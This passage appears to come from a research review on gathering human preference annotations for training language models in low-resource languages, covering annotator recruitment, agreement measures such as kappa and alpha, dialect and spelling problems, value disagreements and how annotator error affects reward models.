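Of the four, only Pariksha has a substantial amount of data in its smallest language. Pariksha set the number of pairs for each language in advance, based on how many models it was testing, and Karya then found people to judge them. In OpenAssistant and Aya, the amounts depended on volunteers' enthusiasm, and in HelpSteer3-Preference they depended on how people had used ChatGPT in the past. However, all ten of Pariksha's languages have tens of millions of speakers, so it does not show that Karya could fill a similar quota in a language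 with 100,000.

### Users of a product

Chat services can collect feedback without recruiting anybody. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or see two answers and pick one, as visitors to Arena do. This feedback costs the developer very little, and it comes from people who wanted an answer to their question. But a thumbs-up rates only a single answer, so developers have to convert it into a comparison or use a different training method.

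The main weakness of user feedback for low-resource languages is that it can come only from people who already use the service in those languages. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot about fertiliser in Hausa and gets a reply in Chinese, as Lemofouet and colleagues did with an untrained model. The farmer will probably try again in English or give up, and either way the developer gets no comparison of two Hausa answers. The worse a model is in a language, the less feedback its developer is likely to receive in that language. Most of Arena's votes are in just four languages, which is consistent with this.

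Users may also ask easier questions when they expect poor answers. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason the multilingual prompts in ShareGPT may be relatively simple, although they did not test it. If they are right, a developer relying on such conversations would learn little about the harder requests people would make of a better model.

This feedback probably leaves out speakers who lack a phone or a data plan, those who cannot read comfortably, and bilingual people who speak one language at home and type in another. A developer who wants their preferences has to seek them out. Many of Karya's workers probably belonged to at least one of these groups.

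### When few people write the language

Gondi, an Indigenous language of central and southern India, had about 2.7 million speakers in the 2011 census. It should have about 5,400 potential annotators under the shares assumed for a language with a million speakers. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that asked speakers to translate Hindi sentences into Gondi by phone. The 219 participants submitted nearly 55,000 sentences. The project didn't collect preference comparisons, but it ran into problems that would affect them too.

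Gondi is mainly a spoken language and has no standard written form. An earlier study found seven dialects whose speakers could not understand one another. Before the translation project began, the citizen journalism group CGNet Swara held workshops to agree on a common vocabulary, and found as many as eight words for water. Participants overwhelmingly wanted Gondi to remain one language, so the group produced a 3,500-word dictionary that favoured the most widely used forms. Mehta and colleagues judged that this common Gondi became "nobody's language". A child who knows only the local word for water, for example, may not find it in the dictionary.

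An annotator comparing two Gondi answers would have the same difficulty. If one answer is in the dialect of Madhya Pradesh and the other in that of Telangana, the annotator's choice may depend more on where they live than on which answer is better. A vendor would need to recruit separately for each dialect, dividing the language's 2.7 million speakers into several smaller pools.

The researchers tried three ways of collecting translations. In 2018, about 20 volunteers met for ten days and translated 230 children's books, or about 8,000 sentences, from Hindi into Gondi. They worked in groups of four or five, in which bilingual people explained the Hindi, people who spoke only Gondi helped find the right words, and those with more education wrote down the translation. The volunteers received food, travel and lodging but no pay.

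In 2020, the team released an app for translating at home. It attracted 164 users, who submitted 17,756 sentences in four months, but only 10,105 were usable. Many people gave up after a few sentences. Six users, most of them CGNet Swara staff, did more than half the work.

The third method was WhatsApp, which people already had on their phones. In early 2021 the researchers paid for each sentence, and quality fell. Some of the most committed translators, who might spend ten minutes on a sentence and ask their neighbours for a word, stopped contributing when they saw others earn more with careless work. The researchers discarded nearly 12,000 sentences and ended the payments. Between May and September, 55 volunteers and staff sent another 37,173 sentences. Fewer than 12,000 of these were usable, because many people had typed Gondi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the script the translation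 model needed.

Gondi speakers later scored a sample from each method. The workshop averaged 65.4, the app 58.6 and WhatsApp 36.5. Only two people scored each method, with 30 sentences apiece, so the gap between the workshop and the app may not mean much. The WhatsApp score is clearly lower, but payment probably doesn't fully explain it, since most of the WhatsApp sentences the team kept seem to date from after the payments ended. Mehta and colleagues point to supervision, since people at the workshop could argue about a word until they agreed, while those at home worked alone.

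Group work would suit comparisons in a language like Gondi, since one literate person could read two answers aloud to several others. But it would be slower, and people who discuss their choices no longer give independent judgments.

A phone line may also reach people who don't read Gondi. During a local election, the researchers set up a number that played voting information in Gondi and then asked questions about it. Callers who answered correctly earned phone credit. The line reached 557 people, more than twice as many as the translation projects, although only about 8% were women. A similar line could play two answers and ask the caller to choose one. The developer would still need a model that can answer in a Gondi dialect the caller understands.

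## How consistent are annotators, and what makes them more so?

Annotators in widely spoken languages can agree closely once they have clear criteria and some practice applying them. The best evidence comes from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which reports that annotators working in Swahili and Gujarati agreed with one another at least as well as those working in German and French. But these annotators rated answers from 1 to 5. Agreement about which of two answers is better matters more for preference training, and it may well be lower. Little of the evidence comes from small languages.

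### Percentages, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items on which two people give the same answer. But people sometimes agree by chance, which is a weakness of this measure. Suppose Amina and Binta each compare 100 pairs of Hausa answers, with one answer in each pair from an old model and one from a new model. The table gives two invented sets of results.

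| | Models of similar quality | New model much better |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new model | 45 | 90 |
| Both prefer the old model | 45 | 0 |
| Only Amina prefers the new model | 5 | 5 |
| Only Binta prefers the new model | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage for chance:

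kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two women would match if each chose at random but picked the new model as often as she really did. When the models are similar, each woman picks the new one half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. When the new model is much better, each picks it 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% and kappa is just below zero. Amina and Binta may still be excellent annotators, but in that case they never agreed that the old model did better, so their 90% agreement is no evidence that they can recognise when it does.

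Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two people choosing between two options, it is almost the same as kappa, but it also works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with rating scales. A common version squares the gap between two ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

High raw agreement with a low kappa also occurs in real comparisons. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) asked two speakers of Northern British English which of two AI answers sounded more like their dialect. On one set of 25 pairs, they agreed 64% of the time, yet kappa was −0.08 and alpha −0.19 because both speakers strongly favoured the same model. The two Australians doing the same task for Australian English agreed at about the level of chance, even on a measure less affected by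 one-sided results. English has more data than any other language, so their low agreement probably came from the question or from answers that were hard to tell apart.

Annotators of early English preference data agreed only moderately. Ouyang and colleagues screened the annotators for InstructGPT, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. If each of two answers won half the time and there were no ties, 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. By that rough standard, Pariksha's 0.54 in ten Indian languages is not unusually low.

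More expert annotators might not have done much better. In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators compared summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that they agreed with each other on about 72% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%, plus or minus four points. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

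### Meta's study of 47 language varieties

Whitehouse and colleagues, most of them at Meta, collected 81,014 annotations of 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English, as well as Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic typed in Latin letters. At least three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, localized tone (fitting local manners and expressions) or localized factuality (getting local facts right). Alpha averaged 0.84 and differed little between the four qualities.

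In a pilot, the researchers tried to judge localized tone in five languages that team members spoke: Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian. A typical prompt in the final dataset asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. The researchers "struggled to reach consistent and reliable agreement" even among themselves.

They responded by rewriting the prompts and writing a rubric for each quality that describes what earns each score. For politeness, an answer gets a 1 if it shows no understanding of formal and informal language, a 3 if it makes no serious mistakes but misses the most suitable polite forms, and a 5 if its tone suits the situation perfectly. The guidelines also split vague ideas into parts. A "helpful" tone, for instance, requires both giving the help the user asked for and showing some empathy.

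The team also screened more than 1,000 annotators. A vendor checked where applicants lived and required them to pass a fluency test in their language. Applicants then took quizzes on the guidelines and a practice test for each quality, with answers the researchers had set in advance. The pass mark was 80%, and expert annotators who scored below it had to retrain.

The team hired these experts separately in 43 of the languages, and they first had to pass a half-hour interview in the language. They supplied reference ratings, which the team used to find mistakes in the vendor's work, and pointed out problems with the guidelines. They could ask the researchers questions in live sessions two or three times a week, while the vendor's annotators had one such session a week.

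To see whether this had helped, Whitehouse and colleagues counted how often two ratings of the same answer were within one point. The table shows the results for localized tone. The final average of 0.84 happens to match the study's average alpha, but the two are different measures.

| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.92 |
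| Italian | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Russian | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.84 |

This measure is lenient. Two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, and more often if they mostly gave high scores, as these annotators did. The final dataset also has only about 40 localized-tone prompts per language, so the fall in Italian and some of the gains could partly be due to chance. For localized factuality, agreement was 0.78 both in the five-language pilot and across all 47 varieties.

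The prompts, guidelines, software and annotators all changed between the pilot and the final study, so we can't tell which change helped most. The researchers also tested the rubrics separately on AI judges. When the judges rated one answer at a time, a rubric raised their accuracy in predicting people's preferences by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Seeing both answers together raised it by 10 to 18 points. If human annotators respond similarly, showing them two answers side by side may matter more than perfecting the rubric.

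Agreement varied little between languages. Swahili and Gujarati had the highest average alphas, at 0.85, while German and Italian had 0.80 and Russian 0.79. Each figure is based on fewer than 150 prompts, so the order means little. But there is no sign that Swahili and Gujarati annotators were less consistent than those working in European languages.

### AI judges trained on the ratings

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested how well AI judges could reproduce people's ratings on 1,766 pairs they had held back. They inferred a judge's preference, or a tie, from its scores for the two answers. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, matched people's preferences on 56% of pairs before training and 61% after training on the human ratings. Guessing evenly between a win, a loss and a tie would give 33%. For local facts, the trained judge matched only 37%. It matched 69% of preferences in Swahili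 and 36% in Swedish, but these figures are very uncertain because each language had only about 39 pairs.

A smaller judge, built on the open model Qwen3-4B, improved only when trained on ratings in many languages. It matched 57% of preferences before training, 60% after training on all the languages, and 56% after training on English alone.

The team then used this smaller judge as a reward model to train a chatbot, and asked both people and the Llama judge to rate the new chatbot and the original in ten of the larger languages. On a five-point scale, the Llama judge rated the new chatbot 0.86 points higher than the original, while people rated it 0.36 points higher. People preferred the new chatbot's answers 56% of the time and the original's 35%, with the rest tied. The researchers suspect that AI judges reward a caricature of how native speakers write.

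### What an alpha of 0.84 means

The human annotators' alpha of 0.84 does not show how often they agreed on preferences. Before any training, and rating one answer at a time, the Qwen judge reached an alpha of 0.81 against the human ratings but matched only 41% of people's preferences. Alpha can be high when raters agree on which answers are terrible and which are good, but a comparison often depends on whether someone gives a 4 or a 5. The human annotators probably agreed on preferences more often than this judge did.

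The two measures of agreement in *MENLO* are also hard to reconcile. Across all 47 varieties, 80% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, so the other 20% were at least two points apart. If alpha is based on squared gaps, those 20% add at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the average squared gap. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so chance would produce an average squared gap of about 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. Alpha could then be at most 1 − 0.8/2.88, or about 0.72, which is below the reported 0.84. *MENLO* may use a version of alpha that weights gaps differently, or calculate the two figures from different sets of ratings. Until this is clear, the comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the 0.84.

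All 47 varieties belong to languages with millions of speakers, and most have a standard spelling that children learn at school. *InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test in smaller West African languages. Five native speakers of Zarma, which has over six million speakers, corrected AI-written questions and answers and classified the errors. After 40 minutes of training, they practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements. Their alpha was 0.793 on 351 examples. In Bambara and Fulfulde, two people per language marked 50 examples as correct or incorrect, with alphas of 0.821 and 0.637. These results are encouraging, but the groups were very small and all the annotators were graduate students in computer science, whom a vendor would struggle to find in the hundreds.

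A rubric also makes annotators more consistent partly by limiting what they judge. One published *MENLO* example is a question in Danish about how to read tiny writing on one's wrist during an exam. Annotators rated the answers for tone, under guidelines that penalised preaching. An answer that declined to help with cheating and offered study tips got a 2, while one that suggested where to put the writing and recommended a small magnifying glass got a 4. Other annotators using the same rubric might well agree, but few developers would want to train a model on that preference.

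The fluency rubric's criteria for the highest score include effective use of bullet points. Bullet points are a convention of chatbots and office documents, and have little to do with sounding like a native Gujarati speaker. Annotators who follow the rubric will agree about bullet points whether or not other Gujarati speakers like them.

Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Two Hausa speakers who have never heard of dahu could both choose the fluent answer about animal welfare. For *INDIC-DIALECT*, Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) recruited two native speakers for each of 11 dialects of Hindi and Odia to translate sentences, and report an average kappa of 0.89. Kappa needs fixed categories, so it isn't obvious how they applied it to translations. They illustrate the dataset with a sentence about cosmic rays in all 11 dialects, but the version in Ganjami, a dialect of Odia, is about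 a report on climate change. This may just be a slip in preparing the illustration, but a high kappa on a sample doesn't rule out such errors in the rest of the data.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

*IndoPref*, the Indonesian dataset, has an even higher alpha than *MENLO*. Two groups of native speakers rated five answers to each prompt from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. Factors other than annotator skill could explain the higher alpha. It compares two groups rather than individuals, so if each group pooled its members' ratings, some individual mistakes would have cancelled out. Many of the prompts were about maths, logic or programming, where it is relatively easy to tell whether an answer addresses the question. The annotators were also few and had similar backgrounds, which could raise agreement without making the ratings more representative.

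The table shows how little some of the best-known scores have in common.

| Project | What annotators did | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranked answers in English | Percentage agreement | 73% |
| Watts and colleagues | Chose an answer or a tie in ten Indian languages | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Rated one quality from 1 to 5 in 47 varieties | Alpha | 0.84 |
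| *IndoPref* | Rated relevance from 1 to 5 in Indonesian | Alpha between two groups | 0.965 |
| Keita and colleagues | Corrected and classified errors in Zarma | Alpha | 0.793 |

The same judgments can produce very different agreement scores depending on how many categories are counted. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in AI training data, annotators judged the dialect of texts on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.357 on the full scale and rose to 0.747 when the researchers merged the four points into two.

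Alpha also tends to be higher when the answers vary widely in quality, because the differences are easier to see. If a developer improves its model until both answers in a pair are good, agreement will probably fall, even if the annotators are as careful as before. To compare the consistency of annotators in two languages, the developer would have to give both groups the same task, with answers of similar quality, and calculate the same measure.

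### Honest mistakes

Some annotators rush, cheat or paste in a chatbot's answer. But annotators doing their best also make mistakes, and several kinds of mistake are especially likely in languages with little data.

The best-studied kind of disagreement arises when people judge a dialect they don't speak. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) analysed 15 datasets whose creators had assigned texts to Arabic speakers at random. Twelve involved tasks such as detecting sarcasm or offensive language. In eight of those twelve, the further a text was from Standard Arabic, the less likely its annotators were to all agree. In one tweet, the writer says they used to like the singer Ricky Martin but found him disgusting after something he said. Two annotators labelled the tweet negative and one labelled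 it positive, perhaps because the third understood only the first half.

Agreement can be misleading, because annotators may choose the same label without understanding the whole text. Three annotators all labelled a comment in a North African dialect as hate speech, but it contained the Standard Arabic insult "you insect", so they could have chosen the right label without understanding the rest.

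Keleg and colleagues recommend sending strongly dialectal texts to speakers of that dialect and letting anyone judge the rest. This would save scarce annotators a lot of work, because in six of the datasets more than half the texts were close to Standard Arabic. *NADI 2024* (2024), a project on identifying Arabic dialects, suggests also having a native speaker of each dialect supervise the work. Its annotators differed in how often they chose "Maybe", so annotators may need some training in when to use a "not sure" option. Nobody seems to have tested either recommendation in a small language, where dialects can split an already small pool of annotators, as they would in Gondi.

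Formal and spoken varieties cause a related problem. Arabic speakers learn Standard Arabic at school and use it in official writing, but chat with friends in dialect. Keleg and colleagues suspect that this habit affects how annotators label a text. In a comparison, an annotator might choose a stiff answer in Standard Arabic over a natural one in Egyptian Arabic because it looks more correct, even if the user asked a casual question in Egyptian. The instructions can prevent this by specifying the variety the answer should use.

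Where spelling is unsettled, an annotator may mark down a good answer for a spelling that another speaker would consider correct. According to *Saar-Voice* (2026), people in the German state of Saarland write their dialect's phrase for "there is" as *es gebbd*, *gebd*, *gäbd*, *gebbt* or *gäbt*, and the same person may spell a word in different ways. Spelling can vary even where an official standard exists. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) found seven forms of the ending that means "a" or "an", of which the Kurdish Academy of Language recognises two. In *Towards English* (2026), a collection of legal texts in Mizo, a language of northeastern India, 159 words, such as *tur* (also written *tûr*), appear both with and without a circumflex.

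A developer can reduce these errors by listing the acceptable spellings, or by telling annotators to ignore spelling unless it changes the meaning. Annotators can still agree when spelling is unsettled. People who type Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters have no official standard to follow, yet both varieties had an alpha of 0.82 in *MENLO*, close to the average across languages.

Many people also mix languages. *Demain, a koy Niamey* uses the French word for "tomorrow" in a Zarma sentence about going to Niamey, the capital of Niger. Keita and colleagues ran it through an AI grammar checker, which flagged the French word as non-standard and the future-tense marker as missing. One suggested correction replaced *demain* with the Zarma word *suba*, while another kept it. Human annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to keep the French word.

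A more serious error is hard for bilingual annotators to notice. Keita and colleagues told their model to keep French technical terms without a common equivalent. The annotators for Bambara and Fulfulde, who all spoke French, reported that bilingual people would find the texts easy to understand, but people who spoke only the local language might not. A team of bilingual annotators could agree perfectly and still approve answers that many users can't follow. Including a few people who speak only the local language would help, but they could not use instructions written in French or English.

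Instructions in English cause problems even for annotators who speak it. Whitehouse and colleagues used English examples in their practice tests, so passing showed only that an annotator could apply the rubric to English answers. The vendor tested fluency in the other language separately, but neither test checked whether the annotator could apply the rubric in Gujarati. For example, the guidelines list "fair" under "tone", in the sense of unbiased and not preachy, but an annotator might read it as "acceptable". Translating the instructions and writing practice questions in the target language would catch such errors, although a developer would need a trusted speaker to mark the answers.

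Translated prompts can also mislead careful annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues wrote prompt templates in English, which native speakers translated and filled in with local details. They acknowledge that prompts written from scratch in each language would have been more natural. One of their Swedish prompts asks about the cultural or historical importance of the "night food" sold at a food stand in Helsingborg. An answer that linked the food to the eating habits of sailors and dockworkers got a 5, while one that mentioned pizza and burgers and denied that night food had any particular cultural importance in Helsingborg got a 3. The second answer may well be more accurate, but the prompt was worded as though there were a tradition to explain.

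## When annotators disagree, is anyone wrong?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer hopes that the user's faith will bring them strength, and another says that healing takes time. If five annotators split three to two over these answers, one of them may have misread something. Or some may be religious and others not, so they want different things and nobody has made a mistake. One of them may also have no settled view and choose the other answer next week.

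The votes look the same in each case, but a developer should correct mistakes and give little weight to choices that annotators wouldn't repeat. Real differences in values are harder to handle because ordinary preference training does not preserve them. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the secular answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds of the secular answer by exp(0.41/β). If β is 0.1 and the starting model gave both answers equally often, a fully trained model would give the secular answer about 98% of the time. Users who share the other 40 annotators' preference would almost never get the answer they wanted.

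### Differences between countries and within them

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets. Annotators often split over formatting, personal taste or whether the model should have refused a request, and sometimes over which of two refusals was better. Nvidia's published version of HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, leaves out items with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it will learn little about such cases.

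In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were, and grouped the countries into eight regions. The regions differed most on comments that mention religion, gender or sexual orientation. One commenter asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups found the comment offensive, while majorities in the other four did not.

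But as few as three people from each region rated each comment, so a regional majority could be two people against one. Agreement was also very low, partly because the researchers had picked many comments that earlier raters disagreed about. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Knowing where someone lived was therefore little help in predicting how they would rate a particular comment.

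Participants could also say they did not understand a comment. Those in North America did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Since some of the comments are about American politics, it seems unlikely that the African participants understood them better. Some may have guessed instead of saying they did not understand.

People also differ over which chatbot they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models in English and rated the answers on a slider. Mistral 7B, a small French model, rose seven places in the ranking when the researchers counted only participants from Africa. But the ranking also changed a lot between random groups of 100 people, so chance may explain part of that rise. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared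 with three others.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", with four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers reflected opposite values and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

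The researchers scored people's choices on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance and individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but followed a similar pattern in all of them. The researchers suspect that countries would differ more on political questions.

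They then scored 21 models' own answers to the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Even with those choices included, many people in each country preferred survival-oriented answers. The models varied more in Hindi, in which some gave more traditional answers.

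### Answers that nobody offered

The narrow range of models' answers also limits which preferences annotators can express. If every answer to the bereaved user is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the warmest one. The developer then records a preference for warmth and doesn't learn whether annotators would prefer a religious answer, however many it hires.

When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model separately, the set included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time, on average across the models. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help, since each answer still tended to reflect the same default values. They then asked for all four answers at once, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". A model that has just written a secular answer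 is then less likely to write another. The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

To test whether deliberately different answers make preferences easier to learn, the team took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose the answers closest to a particular value. They trained Llama models on these choices and compared them with the originals. A small Llama trained by DPO to be more traditional beat the original 81% of the time when the answers were deliberately different, but at most 56% of the time when they were ordinary, even if they came from 21 different models. The gains were smaller for secular values, which the models already favoured. The AI judge also scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human annotators, who are less likely to choose by a single value.

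Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. It covers English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among Llama's default answer and three deliberately different ones. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions were split as well as which answer was most popular.

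Of the five languages, only Hindi has limited data, and it has hundreds of millions of speakers. The method may not work as well in a smaller language, because it needs a model that can write several good answers. A model that mistakes DAHU for an animal charity might describe four different charities. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, and one trained mostly on English might write four answers in Hausa that all express American opinions. A developer could avoid this by paying a few speakers to write the missing answers.

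### People with no settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check that annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. One PRISM participant said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another participant rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later seemed evasive. A slider probably makes this problem look worse than it would be in comparisons, because someone who can't decide between 50 and 100 for a greeting may still know which of two greetings they prefer.

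Ghafouri and colleagues propose several ways to test whether annotators are consistent. A developer can show them the same item twice, reword it, or reverse the order of two answers, as Watts and colleagues did. It can also check whether they take similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change how the same annotator rates it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

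These tests can identify people who answer at random or react to superficial wording, but not someone who consistently misunderstands the task. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while judging different things. An annotator who always makes the same mistake about dahu can also pass.

For their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a cruder measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. They then simulated panels of five annotators and report that removing the half of annotators with the most variation changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13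 points higher, on average, than the other half.

The true effect may be smaller than 18.6%, which seems to be the sum of two results in the appendix. Verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and another 11 changed when the panels came only from the less consistent half. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, so removing a random half of the annotators would probably have changed some verdicts too.

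The measure may also penalise careful annotators. Li and colleagues generated prompts at 11 levels of harm, so most themes probably include both mild and serious requests. An annotator who separates the mild requests about children from the serious ones will look less consistent than one who rates them all as very harmful. Developers who used this measure as a filter could therefore lose some of their best annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether this filter improves a reward model.

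Some annotators may form a view only as they work. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. Their first scores hardly matched on a set of 250 texts, which included some where they had been more than 50 points apart. When two of them scored these texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. They may have developed a similar idea of what "subjective" means. This is rare evidence from a small language, with about a million speakers, but it comes from only two people.

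### One rubric or many opinions?

A developer can ask annotators to apply a shared rubric, as Whitehouse and colleagues did, or to give their own opinions, as Community Alignment does. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
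|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |

The short definition made no real difference. A developer that gives annotators a sentence or two about harmlessness is collecting their opinions, though it may think it is enforcing a standard.

A detailed rubric makes sense for a developer that needs its model to behave predictably. Outsiders can read the rubric and object to a particular rule, which is harder to do with thousands of votes. Disagreement is also easier to interpret, because either an annotator has misapplied a rule or the rule is unclear. But for a small language, the person who decides what the rubric says may well work at a foreign company and not speak the language. Annotators could then agree almost perfectly on values that few of their neighbours share.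 Röttger and colleagues recommend involving marginalised people in writing the guidelines, and using a diverse group of annotators even when everyone follows the same rules.

Asking for opinions lets a developer learn what speakers want, including things it would not have thought to put in a rubric. But opinions are expensive to collect and difficult to interpret. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. With only three, a developer can't tell whether the one who disagrees holds a minority view or clicked the wrong button. If it trains on the majority's choice anyway, it loses the differences of opinion it paid to record.

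A project can use both approaches. The developer doesn't need a survey to establish that dahu is food, and can list acceptable spellings in a rubric. Whether a chatbot should mention God to someone who is grieving depends on what its users want, so the developer has to ask them.

### When a few people speak for everyone

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone else. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their British and American samples, found each group's favourite model, and checked how well it suited the wider population. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people liked less. In the US sample, groups of 100 men were also more likely to do this than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose models that did well on average but served non-white participants worse.

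A small panel can misrepresent a language's speakers by chance alone. If 60% of speakers prefer one answer, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of favouring the other. A permanent team of 14, chosen at random, has a 23% chance of including nobody from a region with 10% of the language's speakers.

Real teams are also far from random samples. Meta wanted its annotators to resemble the users of AI in each country, but 69% of its Indian annotators were men, 74% were under 35 and only 4% were 55 or older. Across the five countries, people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Zhang and colleagues could still select 775 of their 1,192 Indian annotators to match targets for age, gender and ethnicity, although not for education. Such selection is harder in a language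 with only 200 willing annotators, because few can be left out.

This matters most for questions about local life. Five young men from Hyderabad might agree on the best answer to Pariksha's Telugu question about paying for the birth of a first child, even though an older woman from a village could have told them it was wrong, or that her district does things differently.

Balancing age and sex would solve only part of the problem. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Much of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. But people with similar backgrounds still disagreed, so one older woman's ratings can't represent those of all older women.

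Even in a language with 200 annotators, a developer could measure opinion on a limited number of questions. If 100 of them each judged the same 60 prompts, they would produce 6,000 judgments, which would take 500 hours at five minutes per judgment. That is as much work as 2,000 comparisons with three judgments each. The developer could use the results to write a rubric, including rules for when the model should offer more than one view, and have a smaller team apply it to other prompts. None of these studies tested this approach in a small language. For Cherokee, which has at most about 20 potential annotators, the developer could ask all of them.

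## How much does annotator error harm the trained model?

Random mistakes mainly cost a developer money, because they partly cancel out over many comparisons and collecting more comparisons makes up for them. Mistakes that most annotators share don't cancel out, and a model trained on them learns the wrong answer more firmly as the dataset grows. Developers can't tell the two kinds of mistake apart from agreement scores alone.

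### Random mistakes

Suppose that careful annotators would choose an answer with probability p, and that a slip, such as a misclick or a misread word, then reverses each choice with probability e. The answer's share of the recorded choices is

1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

so its margin over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. If 95% of careful Hausa speakers would choose the millet answer to the dahu question and e is 16%, the recorded share is 81%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores falls from about 2.9 to 1.4. The millet answer still wins, so a developer with enough comparisons would still get the order right.

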